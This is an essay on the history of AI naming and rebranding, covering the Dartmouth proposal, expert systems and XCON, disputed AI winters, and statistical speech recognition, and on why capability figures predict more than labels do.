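# What past cycles of AI rebranding reveal about forecasting general intelligence

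## Names, abilities and forecasts

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the usual name for research on machines that do things for which people need intelligence, such as proving theorems, translating a text or holding a conversation. The name dates from 1955. Researchers, companies and governments have since done much of the same work under other names, including expert systems, machine learning, cognitive computing, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Several of these names attracted a lot of funding and then went out of fashion, and some came back. The machines improved over the same seventy years, but not always when the names were popular.

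That mismatch is a practical problem for people who have to act on announcements. If a company presents a new model as a step towards general intelligence, or a government opens an institute for superintelligence, a forecaster has to decide whether to change an estimate, and an official has to decide whether an existing rule applies. Both need to know what the system can do that earlier systems could not, and they can rarely learn that from the name in the announcement.

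### Labels and capabilities

A label is the name of a technology or a goal, separate from what the systems can do. A capability is what a system can do, and a useful description of it gives the tasks, the success rate, the conditions and the cost. "Our system reads contracts like a lawyer" is mostly a label. "Our system finds 90% of termination clauses in English-language leases, at forty cents a lease" (an invented example) describes a capability that somebody can check.

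Terminological inflation occurs when people use a stronger label without a matching gain in capability, or weaken what a label requires. The computing historian Thomas Haigh describes an early case in the *Communications of the ACM* column *Conjoined Twins* (2023). Edmund Berkeley, who wrote the first popular book on computers, *Giant Brains* (1949), called any device a mechanical brain if it handled information, moved it between its own parts and had flexible control over the order of its operations. By that standard, every digital computer was already thinking, and so was a kit that readers could build at home from two light bulbs, some relays and two paper-tape readers.

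In other cases the ability grows under a different name. Over Christmas 1955 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon devised the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems by searching through possible chains of deduction and dropping the unpromising ones. Simon told students that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine. Their techniques did startlingly well on textbook theorems but disappointingly on other problems. Later theorem provers were far more capable, but Haigh, drawing on Stephanie Dick's research, reports that they used techniques nobody presented as a model of human thought and that their builders did not brand them as AI. Anyone who tracked machine proof only through work labeled AI would have missed most of the improvement.

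Rebranding means giving existing work a new label, or moving an old label to different work. The people who tried to charter a "Teleological Society" in 1945 later relaunched their work as cybernetics, the study of how animals and machines steer themselves towards goals. The label "AI" has moved to different work. It now refers almost exclusively to neural networks, which learn patterns from large amounts of data, but the leading AI textbooks of the early 1980s left them out.

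### How the field got its name

In the early 1950s, John McCarthy, a young mathematician, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, were collecting papers for a book. McCarthy wanted a title that would attract work on machines and intelligence, but Shannon found such phrases too flashy and insisted on *Automata Studies*. To McCarthy's disappointment, most of the papers they received were mathematics about automata. *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* (Artzi, 2025) quotes two standard histories, by Margaret Boden and Pamela McCorduck, that both trace McCarthy's insistence on the bolder name "artificial intelligence" to this episode. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy gives a more practical reason, which is that there was going to be a summer workshop and "I had to call it something".

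The workshop took place at Dartmouth College in 1956. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to support a two-month study by ten people. They conjectured that it is possible in principle to describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The proposal listed seven problems, including how to program a computer to use language, arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts, measure how efficient a calculation is, and build machines that improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a summer. McCarthy later called the hope of fast progress much too optimistic.

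In a review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy explained that he chose the new term partly to escape association with cybernetics, whose concentration on analog feedback he thought misguided. He also wanted to avoid having to either accept Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, as a guru or argue with him. At Dartmouth, Newell and Simon preferred the name "complex information processing".

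Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says the name "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since its first use, when it grouped diverse problems together and appealed to a funder. Artzi looked for nefarious motives behind the name and found ordinary academic marketing and an effort to claim a research area.

The funder's reply fits Artzi's reading better. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Robert Morison of the foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks and called the idea a "modest gamble". He described the subject as "this new field of mathematical models for thought" and said it was still hard to grasp clearly. If the label had dazzled Morison, he probably would not have cut the request nearly in half or used a different description. In 1955 the name seems to have been more useful for distinguishing a group of researchers from those in neighbouring fields than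 for raising money.

### A brand or a shared goal

Haigh's larger claim is that AI has worked as a brand ever since. In the summary of a talk at a Vienna research institute, IWM's *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh says people have applied this brand to "a rotating cast of technologies" that have had little to do with one another or with how minds work. Haigh doesn't mean the word as an insult, and grants in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* that every discipline is in a sense a brand, but finds AI unusually vague about which methods it covers.

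The evidence is a set of cases in which similar work was or was not called AI, depending on who did it, where, and who funded it. In 1968 a team at the Stanford Research Institute that was programming a robot called Shakey to plan its route published the path-finding algorithm A*. The algorithm's three creators became prominent in AI. Edsger Dijkstra had earlier created a closely related algorithm for the same job, with no connection to AI. George Dantzig's linear programming, a method for optimising systems too complex to search in full, was never called AI either. Haigh also cites a 1984 warning from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who imagined a funding collapse in which "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects". By Haigh's account, everything McDermott imagined had happened by 1989.

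McCarthy instead saw the field as held together by its subject. His *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), notes for a reply to a hostile British review by the mathematician James Lighthill, defines AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms, apart from their applications and from how humans or animals realise them. On that definition, techniques can change while the subject stays the same. *History of Ideas in the Science of AI* (2026) similarly describes research threads in which ideas emerge, mutate, recombine and sometimes fade. Bender denies that "AI" refers to any coherent set of technologies, but accepts that the field can be understood as a search for methods that generalise across tasks.

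Neural networks are a good test of both accounts. They were the third problem listed in the field's 1955 founding document. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the AI label narrowed to programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and researchers worked on neural networks under names such as pattern recognition and machine learning. Today the label covers little besides neural networks. Their place in the founding document suggests that AI is more than a brand, but a shared goal alone doesn't easily explain why the field's name excluded for decades the technique that later did most to advance that goal.

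Haigh concedes part of this, describing early AI as a general goal that left plenty of space for different approaches. So the label is some evidence of people's goals, but poor evidence of which techniques they use and worse evidence of how well those techniques work.

### Winters, general intelligence and forecasts

An AI winter is a period when funding for, and interest in, work labelled AI fall sharply. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, also include reduced progress in their definition. It is safer to leave progress out, because we need to find out whether it stops when funding does. Bender notes that research on practical tasks continues during the winters, often under other names.

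Accounts differ on which AI winters happened. Many place the first between 1974 and 1980, after Lighthill's report and a tightening of American military research funding. Haigh disputes this in the *Communications of the ACM* column *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023). He reports that membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. He also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in print through the 1970s, after stalling in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age.

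These series count people and words, not dollars, and Haigh allows that the few elite laboratories may have suffered. Still, the series weaken the view that names simply follow funding, because the name kept spreading while money tightened at the best-known sites.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine with the breadth of human mental abilities. Definitions differ enough that a claim about AGI is hard to assess unless its author defines the term. Haigh, in the *Communications of the ACM* column *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), treats the term as a revival of the field's early dream of human-like intelligence, from which researchers had gradually distanced themselves. Haigh credits Shane Legg, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind, with popularising the term. Haigh also dismisses chatbot reasoning as fakery because ChatGPT failed altered versions of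 a well-known probability puzzle. Newer models have made that verdict outdated, but the history of the names does not depend on it.

A forecast is a probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. Simon declared in 1960 that machines would be technically able to take over all human functions in organisations in "much less than 25 years". He gave a rough deadline but no probability, and he did not say what observation would count as success. His claim failed on any reasonable reading, but a less extreme claim with the same gaps could stay in dispute for years.

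### Why the hype cycle predicts little

People often use a picture where they need a forecast. The best known is the hype cycle, which the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen explain it as a merger of two curves plotted against time. One is a bell-shaped curve of expectations, which climbs as excitement spreads from person to person and drops when the technology's limits show. The other is an S-shaped curve of technical maturity, slow at first, then fast, then level. The combined line has five stages:

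- an innovation trigger, when a new idea draws attention;
- a peak of inflated expectations;
- a trough of disillusionment, when projects fail and investment falls;
- a slope of enlightenment, as users find out what the technology is good for;
- a plateau of productivity.

This is a reasonable description of some past technologies, but it is harder to apply to a technology's current position. While the line is rising, an observer can't tell whether it reflects a passing fad, the early part of a long technical improvement, or both. That becomes clear only when the line falls or fails to fall. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen acknowledge that the literature only sketches how the two curves interact and gives firms and investors limited guidance on when to enter or leave.

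AI complicates this further because it is many technologies with overlapping cycles. Software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, have been through more than one cycle. In 1996 one reviewer wrote that companies that did not invest in agents might be committing commercial suicide. Three years later the same reviewer conceded that expectations had been too high. By late 2024 agents were again at the centre of the excitement about AI. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen say that the earlier disappointment proves nothing about the current cycle.

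Their own attempt to chart the history shows how much the result depends on who draws it. They put sixteen published illustrations of AI's summers and winters on one scale, scoring each picture's highest point as +10 and its lowest as −10. This makes the shapes comparable but discards their sizes, so a mild dip in one picture and a collapse in another can both score −10. None of the sixteen showed the Semantic Web, an effort to make web pages readable by reasoning programs. It produced a research boom between 2000 and 2010, years that most of the pictures mark as winter.

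### The labels by date

Readers can check each entry in a dated list of labels, though the list is less elegant than a curve. The periods below overlap, and the last column names only the main or best-documented funders. Haigh, in another column for *Communications of the ACM*, describes the expert systems boom of the 1980s as a government-funded bubble and says the real AI winter, a two-decade slump, began when it burst.

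| Period | Label | What people sold under it | Who paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1940s and 1950s | Giant brains, cybernetics | Digital computers; machines that steer themselves and learn | US military for most computers; Macy Foundation for the cybernetics conferences |
| 1955 to 1970s | Artificial intelligence | Programs for logic, games and language; early robots | Rockefeller Foundation, then the US Air Force, Navy and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
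| 1980s | Expert systems, knowledge-based systems | Programs that apply coded specialist knowledge | Governments, start-up investors |
| 1990s and 2000s | Software agents, Semantic Web | Programs that act for users online; machine-readable web data | A broad range of companies, for agents |
| 2010s | Machine learning, deep learning | Neural networks that recognise images and speech, translate and play games | Google, Facebook, Microsoft |
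| 2010s | Cognitive computing | Services built on Watson, IBM's quiz-show winner of 2011 | IBM |
| 2020s | Artificial intelligence again, AGI, superintelligence | Language models and other systems that generate text and images | Investors, large technology companies |

### The order of the work

Judging a claim goes more easily in a fixed order, because each step uses the result of the one before.

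1. Trace the name: who used it, who paid, and what the systems did. McCarthy recommended two neglected sources for this, old grant proposals, which record what researchers hoped to do, and funders' memoranda, which record what the funders thought they were buying. Expert systems, machine learning, cognitive computing and AGI are the main cases.
2. Ask what the name earns the people who use it.
3. Set a starting estimate from the record of past forecasts, before the new claim has a chance to colour it.
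4. Turn the claim into a question with a date and written conditions for yes and no.
5. Check the evidence, beginning with test results and going on to results in actual use.
6. Revise the starting estimate by as much as the evidence justifies.
7. Write the rule or the budget in terms of what systems can do, so that it still applies after the next change of name.

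## Tracing the name, the money and the results of expert systems

Tracing a name means collecting four series of figures and keeping them apart:

- how often people use the label, in books, paper titles or conference programmes;
- how much governments, investors and companies spend on work that carries it;
- what the systems can do, on a stated task and with a stated error rate;
- what users gain, after paying for the system and its upkeep.

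Comparing all four series over the same dates shows whether one can safely stand in for another. People take heavy spending as a sign that the systems work, and a term's disappearance as a sign that they never did. Each series should have its own source where possible, because otherwise a single vendor's brochure could supply all four.

Expert systems are a good first exercise because the boom is over and some of the builders kept careful records. An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to a narrow problem. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) says that promoters in the 1980s often presented "expert systems" as a less controversial alternative to "artificial intelligence".

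### How an expert system works

An expert system has three main parts. The rules express the specialist's knowledge in the form "if these things are true, do that". The working memory holds the facts of the current case. The inference engine is a general program that compares the rules with the facts, picks a rule whose conditions are all met, carries out its action and starts again. The action usually changes the facts, so a different rule may apply on the next round.

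The engine contains no knowledge of the subject. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford extracted the engine from Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood infections, producing an empty "shell" that could take rules about another subject. A knowledge engineer filled a shell by interviewing specialists, writing rules, running test cases and going back to the specialists about the mistakes.

Here is an invented system for checking computer orders, with three rules:

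- Controller rule: if a disk drive has no controller, add one and connect the drive to it.
- Slot rule: if a controller has no slot and the cabinet has a free one, put the controller there.
- Finish rule: if every drive has a controller and every controller has a slot, print the assembly plan.

A customer orders a cabinet and one disk drive. At first, only the controller rule applies, so the engine adds a controller. Then the slot rule applies, then the finish rule, and the customer gets a correct plan.

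Suppose the manufacturer brings out a drive with a built-in controller, and nobody updates the rules. The order lists no controller, so the engine adds one that the customer doesn't need, gives it a slot and prints a plan that looks as sound as the first. To fix this, an engineer adds a rule: if a disk drive has no controller and is the new model, mark it as having one. Both this rule and the controller rule now fit the new drive, so the engine must choose between them. OPS, a rule language from Carnegie Mellon University, selects the rule that matches more facts, on the assumption that it is more specialised. The engine therefore marks the drive, and the controller rule no longer applies.

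One such repair takes little work, but products and procedures keep changing. Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, calls this weakness brittleness, meaning that the systems gave unreliable results at or beyond the edge of their knowledge. They also lacked common sense and could not learn. In the 1980s, Doug Lenat's Cyc project set out to write down everyday knowledge too, and Lenat put the effort at about 2,000 person-years. Haigh reports that it proved impossible to build a single consistent body of such knowledge, though a company still develops Cyc.

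### XCON's abilities and savings

The most famous expert system, R1 (later called XCON), checked customers' orders for computers from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC offered so many options that most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Somebody had to make sure each order was complete and work out where some 90 components would go. DEC had tried and failed to automate this with conventional programs. R1 came out of work that John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon began in December 1978.

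John McDermott reports in his history of the project, *The Formative Years* (1981), that the first version had about 250 rules and took three person-months. It could handle simple orders, and McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. By September 1979 it had about 750 rules, because special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Haigh's figure of 480 rules for the first release may include only configuration rules. One published rule has eight conditions and only starts the check for panel space for one type of module.

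DEC then ran a proper test of the program on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the output, spending about an hour on most orders. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them at a level of detail that the human configurers never worked out. Even if each mistake affected a different order, the program configured 38 of the 50 correctly, or 76%, against a target of 75%. The program changed during the test, because McDermott and a DEC engineer fixed the faults after each batch of ten orders. Still, the test had a task, a sample and an error count, which is more than most announcements of the period offered.

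By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, which puts the savings at $25 million a year. DEC itself reported savings of more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system. Maintaining XCON cost $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars, according to Feigenbaum in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of expert-system founders. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems.

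Estimates of savings depend on a guess about what the work would otherwise have cost, and DEC had a reason to guess high. But even the lower estimate is about nine times Feigenbaum's figure for upkeep, so XCON very probably paid for itself.

XCON was a poor guide to what other buyers of expert systems could expect. McDermott and a colleague nearly started with DEC's older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many supported components and vaguer rules for combining them. McDermott thought that if they had, DEC would probably never have adopted the program. Haigh says that almost every textbook or magazine discussion of expert systems cited XCON, so readers were generalising from a problem that happened to be the right size.

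At the founders' meeting, Denny Brown of the company Teknowledge described another success, a program for General Motors' finance arm that looked for fraud and mismanagement in car dealers' accounts. While the program was still in development, a dealer's bankruptcy cost the client $8 million. The team ran the unfinished program on the dealer's earlier books, and it detected the problem in those from about a year before the bankruptcy. However, the team already knew that the dealer had failed, and Brown didn't say how many false alarms the program gave. A Procter & Gamble project is better evidence, because auditors confirmed that it returned twice the investment in its first two years.

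Capable programs did not always produce gains, though. Senator points out that even a program that solved medical diagnosis would do little to raise doctors' productivity, because diagnosis is a small part of their job.

### The label in print and at conferences

Haigh used Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts phrases in a large collection of English texts. "Expert systems" surged in the 1980s and was as common as "artificial intelligence" by late in the decade. Both phrases then fell steeply. By 2010, "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as it had at its peak.

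Conference attendance began to fall while the phrase was still spreading in books, perhaps because books take years to write and publish. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its low around 1999. Paul Harmon, who covered the industry as a market analyst, told the founders' meeting that he would check attendance and the number of exhibitors first. Anyone repeating the exercise today can use Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences*, but it mixes in-person and virtual attendance, and one conference's spike in 2021 probably came from going online.

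Senator counted words in paper titles at the main American AI conference, AAAI. Eight titles had "expert" or "expert system" in 1980, and nine did in 1982. These counts measure use of the label and miss most of the work, because only four of the 23 papers that described applications in 1982 used the word.

From 1989, a sister conference accepted only applications already in use. "Expert" appears in 21 of its 73 titles from 1989 to 1991 and in 16 of 86 from 1992 to 1996. Over the same years, expert systems disappeared from the titles at the research conference. So people running such systems kept the word for years after researchers dropped it, and counting only research papers would make the collapse look much more complete.

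For the present boom, Senator counted AAAI titles containing "large language model" or "LLM" and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. That rise is far too steep to be an accident of counting. Comparing 264 with the eight papers of 1980 is less informative, because the conference is much larger now and Senator gives raw counts instead of shares of all papers.

### The money

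The public funding was largely a response to rivalry with Japan. In 1981 Japan presented its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $500 million national programme to develop new computers and AI software. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) recounts that Feigenbaum praised the project in a keynote speech in Tokyo, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. In 1983 he and Pamela McCorduck published a book calling for a national response. Garvey notes that the Japanese plan was hardly one to dominate the world economy, since it included no commercial products.

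Governments responded to the warning by funding research. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, worth $1 billion over a decade. Feigenbaum later said that the book had definitely helped sell it. Britain put $500 million into the Alvey programme, and the European ESPRIT programme received $1.5 billion over five years. The four budgets add up to about $3.5 billion, but only part of that went to expert systems. Strategic Computing also paid for microelectronics, parallel supercomputers and computer vision.

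Senator puts commercial investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. Some of the demand behind it was misleading. Brad Allen of Inference, which sold tools for building expert systems, recalled at the founders' meeting that the company was taking in a million dollars a month just after its product shipped. He said that federal spending had distorted the young companies' idea of their market, and that the buyers were early adopters trying out the technology. Many then decided that it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves. Such sales belong in the spending series because they don't show that the buyer gained anything.

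Fear of Japan also explains the timing of public funding better than any technical result does. XCON had been in regular use since January 1980, well before the Western programmes began.

### The 1984 panel and what followed

At AAAI's 1984 conference, a panel discussed whether the AI boom, then near its height, would end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the panel's transcript, is a rare record of what informed people expected. Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired the panel, gave his warning about renamed projects as the last step of a worst case in which, within five years, Strategic Computing fails, Japan quits, every start-up goes under and large companies lose interest. He added that he did not think this, or even a milder version, very likely.

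The other speakers disagreed about both the mechanism and the outcome. Roger Schank, also of Yale, expected trouble from big business. He said companies were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject, and that when those groups disappointed, executives would complain to senior Defense Department officials. John McDermott, XCON's builder, thought disappointed customers would simply become better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted a shakeout among the companies but expected government funding to hold or grow.

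A member of the audience then asked for successful systems other than XCON. John McDermott named several, but said he did not know how much their owners used them or how much money the systems saved. This was weak evidence for a boom that was attracting public programmes worth billions.

Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the collapse was taking place just as the worst case described. Checked item by item, the match is looser:

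- DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and later redirected its computing research towards high-performance machines. Its speech recognition work went well, however.
- Japan's project continued into the 1990s.
- Several leading start-ups survived for years. Senator records that larger firms bought Carnegie Group in 1998 and Inference in 1999, that Teknowledge ceased to operate between 2007 and 2010, and that IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019.
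- Researchers did avoid the term "AI" in proposals, in favour of phrases such as "decision support" and "optimization".

Ohlander was right about the shakeout but wrong about the money. Haigh attributes the bust to most companies being unable to build the skills to use the software well, and Schank's account of the corporate groups comes closest to this explanation. Firms that had bought a system to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain it.

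The renaming started before the bust. A man from one of the fifty largest American companies told the 1984 panel that his group was already replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop the term "AI", to keep expectations under control. Attendance kept rising for two more years. A change of name can therefore reflect caution in good times, so it is a poor way to date a collapse.

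### Which series moved together

| Series | Around 1980 | 1985–86 | 1989–90 | Late 1990s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | Eight "expert" titles at AAAI | Conference attendance peaks | "Expert systems" near its peak in print | Attendance reaches its low |
| Money | DARPA pays for research behind XCON's rule language | About $1 billion a year from companies, plus public programmes | DARPA has moved on; start-ups struggle for funds | Larger firms buy some surviving vendors |
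| Capability | XCON makes 12 mistakes in 50 orders | XCON at 95–98% accuracy | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| Users' gain | XCON enters regular use | $25 million a year reported for XCON | DEC needs 59 maintenance staff | Spread across other products, hard to measure |

Use of the term "expert systems" and funding for them rose together and fell within a few years of each other, but the figures are too coarse to show which changed first. The systems already had substantial capabilities before the public money arrived, and there is no evidence that XCON got worse when the term went out of fashion. The missing performance figures also call for caution, because people have less reason to publish how well systems work once their label loses its appeal.

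This supports part of the view that names follow funding. But a real result came first, and promoters exaggerated it to sell the boom. Haigh says that in the 1980s people used "expert system" for anything that automated a complex process with coded rules. Schank told the panel about a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies and believed that such a system held everything a person knew. When Schank replied that nobody could do that yet, the developer insisted that this was what expert systems were.

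"Knowledge-based system" was a more modest name. Senator explains that it no longer implied matching experts, only competent reasoning that an organisation could apply consistently.

Relational databases, which store business records in linked tables, are a useful comparison. They too began as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, and start-ups with university ties sold them in the same decade. Unlike expert systems, they became standard in large companies. Brian McCune, another of the founders, gave the plausible explanation that database products replaced systems every company already had, while expert-system tools were far from doing so. Other founders blamed the difficulty of the tools or the quality of their chief executives. The founders had their own records to defend, but most of their explanations concern users' gains, the series that publicity about expert systems covered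 least.

### The disputed winter of the 1970s

Senator calls the slump after expert systems the second AI winter and dates the first from the mid-1970s to 1980. Garvey, who also recognizes the earlier winter, argues that the field's pioneers had promised too much. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec recalling that the Pentagon's agency cut contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing.

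Haigh's denial rests on the growth of SIGART's membership and the spread of the phrase in print. The group grew more than fivefold between 1969 and 1978, while the society it belonged to grew by less than half. In the Communications of the ACM column on the 1970s, Haigh gives other reasons for the cuts. A 1973 law barred the Pentagon's agency from funding research without a direct military purpose. In Britain, the Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's critical report to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory in Edinburgh.

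The two sides are mostly looking at different measures. Moravec was talking about contracts at elite laboratories, which Haigh's figures don't cover. In 1984 Ohlander, relying on colleagues' memories, said that DARPA had sacrificed its speech programme in the 1970s but that most of its AI funding had stayed intact, which fits both accounts. Capability also kept growing. When DARPA's money for the Shakey robot ran out, Peter Hart, one of the robot's builders, moved to PROSPECTOR, an expert system for finding mineral deposits.

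If a winter requires both funding and interest to fall sharply, the American 1970s don't qualify, because interest rose and the known cuts were concentrated in a few places. Britain in the same period fits the definition better, since support there does seem to have collapsed. Haigh notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s, so even the later winter was not worldwide. By this definition, the American record contains only one clear winter, which gives little basis for estimating the chance of another.

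### How the present boom differs and how it could end

Senator sees large language models as another way of capturing knowledge, and they differ most from expert systems in how they capture it. Engineers wrote an expert system's rules by hand, so people could read them. A language model learns from text on the internet, which gives it far broader knowledge, but nobody has checked that knowledge and it is hard to inspect. Learning from text also avoids the interviews with specialists that made expert systems slow to build.

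The scale is also different. Senator cites corporate AI investment of more than $252 billion in 2024, against about $1 billion in 1985. American prices roughly tripled in between, so the real increase was more than eightyfold. Manufacturers built the special computers of the 1980s in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories, and cheaper general-purpose workstations overtook them. Today's AI chips come from some of the world's richest companies and fit into ordinary computing infrastructure.

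None of this guarantees that the current cycle will end differently. Larger investment also means larger losses if the gains to users fall short. Senator, writing in 2025, deliberately left aside what language models would prove able to do. They have improved greatly since, so the comparison is more useful for understanding the label and the money than for judging capability.

Senator proposes three ways a boom can end. Disillusionment follows unrealistic expectations. Research money dries up, companies shut pilot projects and people avoid the term AI in proposals. Realism is a slow deflation, as people learn the technology's limits and use it as one component among others. In an explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did after the hype of the late 1990s. For language models, Senator hopes for realism and considers it far more likely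 than either extreme, but does not rule out explosion.

The label could fade in any of these cases. After disillusionment, people stop using the technology, and after realism or explosion, they may use it so routinely that they no longer mention it. A forecaster could not tell which had happened from a fall in the number of titles containing "large language model", but might be able to tell from figures on what users gain.

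Senator puts expert systems under disillusionment, which is fair for the companies, but the technique did better. Feigenbaum remembered that some Oracle employees attended a tutorial he gave in the mid-1980s and told him before it ended that they could build the whole technique into their database and did not need his industry. Oracle later added rule processing to its database, and other companies sold similar software under new names.

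## Machine learning and cognitive computing, where name and progress came apart

Forecasters who rely on names can miss progress that nobody calls AI, and they can expect too much of a system because it has an impressive name. Both mistakes were easy to make after the expert systems market collapsed. Between about 1990 and 2012, machines got much better at recognising speech, reading handwriting and playing chess while the AI label was out of favour. IBM then sold the technology behind a quiz-playing program to hospitals as "cognitive computing".

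### Work that lost the label and work that never had it

Companies kept using the rule-based technique behind expert systems. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that it returned in the 1990s as "business logic", the coded rules a firm's software uses to decide, for instance, whether a customer gets credit. Network security also came to depend on automated rules. Some AI groups inside large companies continued under other names because the AI label no longer brought them money or respect.

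By contrast, most people who worked on neural networks in the 1990s had not been calling their work AI, because the AI field had long excluded the technique. Haigh cites the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who argues that pattern recognition researchers had always been a largely separate community, often based in engineering schools. People who looked for patterns in a company's sales records often called their work data mining.

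Bell Labs produced the first prominent success. From the mid-1980s, its researchers trained networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes. During training, a program adjusts the strengths of the network's connections after each mistake, until the network reads most people's handwritten sevens as 7. In 1996, after successful field trials, the technology went into NCR's commercial cheque-reading machines.

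A count of people at AI conferences would have missed much of this work. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which began in 1987, had far outgrown the main American AI conference by the 2010s. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, as chair of Europe's main AI conference, invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee and found that few were interested. A count based on official categories would have missed other work. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen point out that the standard classification of computer science puts the Semantic Web under information systems, although its original plan centred on intelligent agents.

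### Two approaches to speech

In the 1970s the Pentagon's ARPA and IBM both worked on speech recognition, but only ARPA classed the work as artificial intelligence. ARPA set up its programme in 1971, and IBM formed its group a year later. Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that IBM became interested because it feared computers would soon be powerful enough for every purpose, and somebody suggested that speech would use up a lot of computing power.

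Most of ARPA's contractors relied on templates and hand-written rules. Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's group, was an information theorist and treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. Given a recorded sound A, the program looks for the string of words W that makes this product largest:

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability of the sound A if someone says W. The second is the probability that anyone would say W.

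Suppose a recording fits "the keys are over there" and "the keys are over their" equally well. The first factor is the same for both, so the choice depends on the second. IBM's group estimated the second factor by counting three-word sequences in a large body of text. If "are over" comes before "there" 90 times and before "their" twice (invented figures), the program writes "there". But a sequence that never appears in the text would get a probability of zero, so the program could never recognise it. The group solved this by mixing in the frequencies of word pairs and single words.

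The program does all this without knowing what keys are. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, a review co-written by the speech researchers Baker and Reddy, reports that AI experts doubted that such a simple model could represent the higher levels of language. It attributes the field's later progress mainly to statistical learning, supported by more data and computing power. The two camps weren't completely separate, though. Jelinek thought the best system in ARPA's programme was Dragon, which James and Janet Baker had built as students using statistical methods.

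By 1984 IBM's Tangora system could transcribe sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary if the speaker paused between words and had first trained it on their voice. Accounts of its speed conflict. Haigh says a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence, while Jelinek says his group kept its promise of essentially real-time performance by that year. They may be describing different versions. By the end of the 1990s, a product called Dragon NaturallySpeaking produced usable transcriptions of continuous speech on home computers.

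### What the measurements showed

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected performance records from several fields, and the chess series is among the longest. It uses the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should take about 76% of the points. The best programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, fairly steadily from 1985 to 2007. At that rate, a 2007 program would be rated 850 points above a 1990 program and should take more than 99% of the points. Grace attributes roughly half the gain to faster hardware. Software clearly contributed too, because on equivalent hardware a later version of the program Rybka was rated about 200 points above the version that led the field in 2006.

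Speech researchers measure the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers, a strong recogniser had an error rate of 43% in 1995. Cambridge University's reached 19.3% in 2000, and IBM's reached 15.2% in a 2004 evaluation. News broadcasts were easier, and *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate on them fell from 16.2% to 13.5% in a year.

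| Task | Usual name for the field | Measured change | Main weakness of the figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing chess | Computer chess | About 50 Elo points a year, 1985–2007 | Hardware accounts for about half |
| Transcribing telephone calls | Speech recognition | Errors fell from 43% in 1995 to 15.2% in 2004 | Separate evaluations |
| Parsing sentences | Natural language processing | Accuracy rose from 60–77% in 1989 to 93.2% in 2008 | Different tests |
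| Planning and scheduling with integer programming | Operations research | Some solvers roughly doubled in speed each year | Fast progress drew attention to the example |

A forecaster who tracked only the term "artificial intelligence" would have seen steep falls in both attendance at AI conferences and use of the term in print. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for a long stretch before 2011. The forecaster could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded from these signs that the field was stagnating.

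Some of the money was also budgeted under other names. Grace cites figures showing that the US Defense Department's annual funding for biometrics, which includes face recognition, rose from $376.8 million in fiscal year 2007 to $769.7 million in 2011. Somebody adding up AI budgets could easily have left this money out.

Performance records also have biases. Grace warns that people tend to report on problems where progress has been fastest, and that easily measured qualities may improve faster than the ones users care about. Contests with rules fixed in advance are therefore better evidence than examples picked afterwards.

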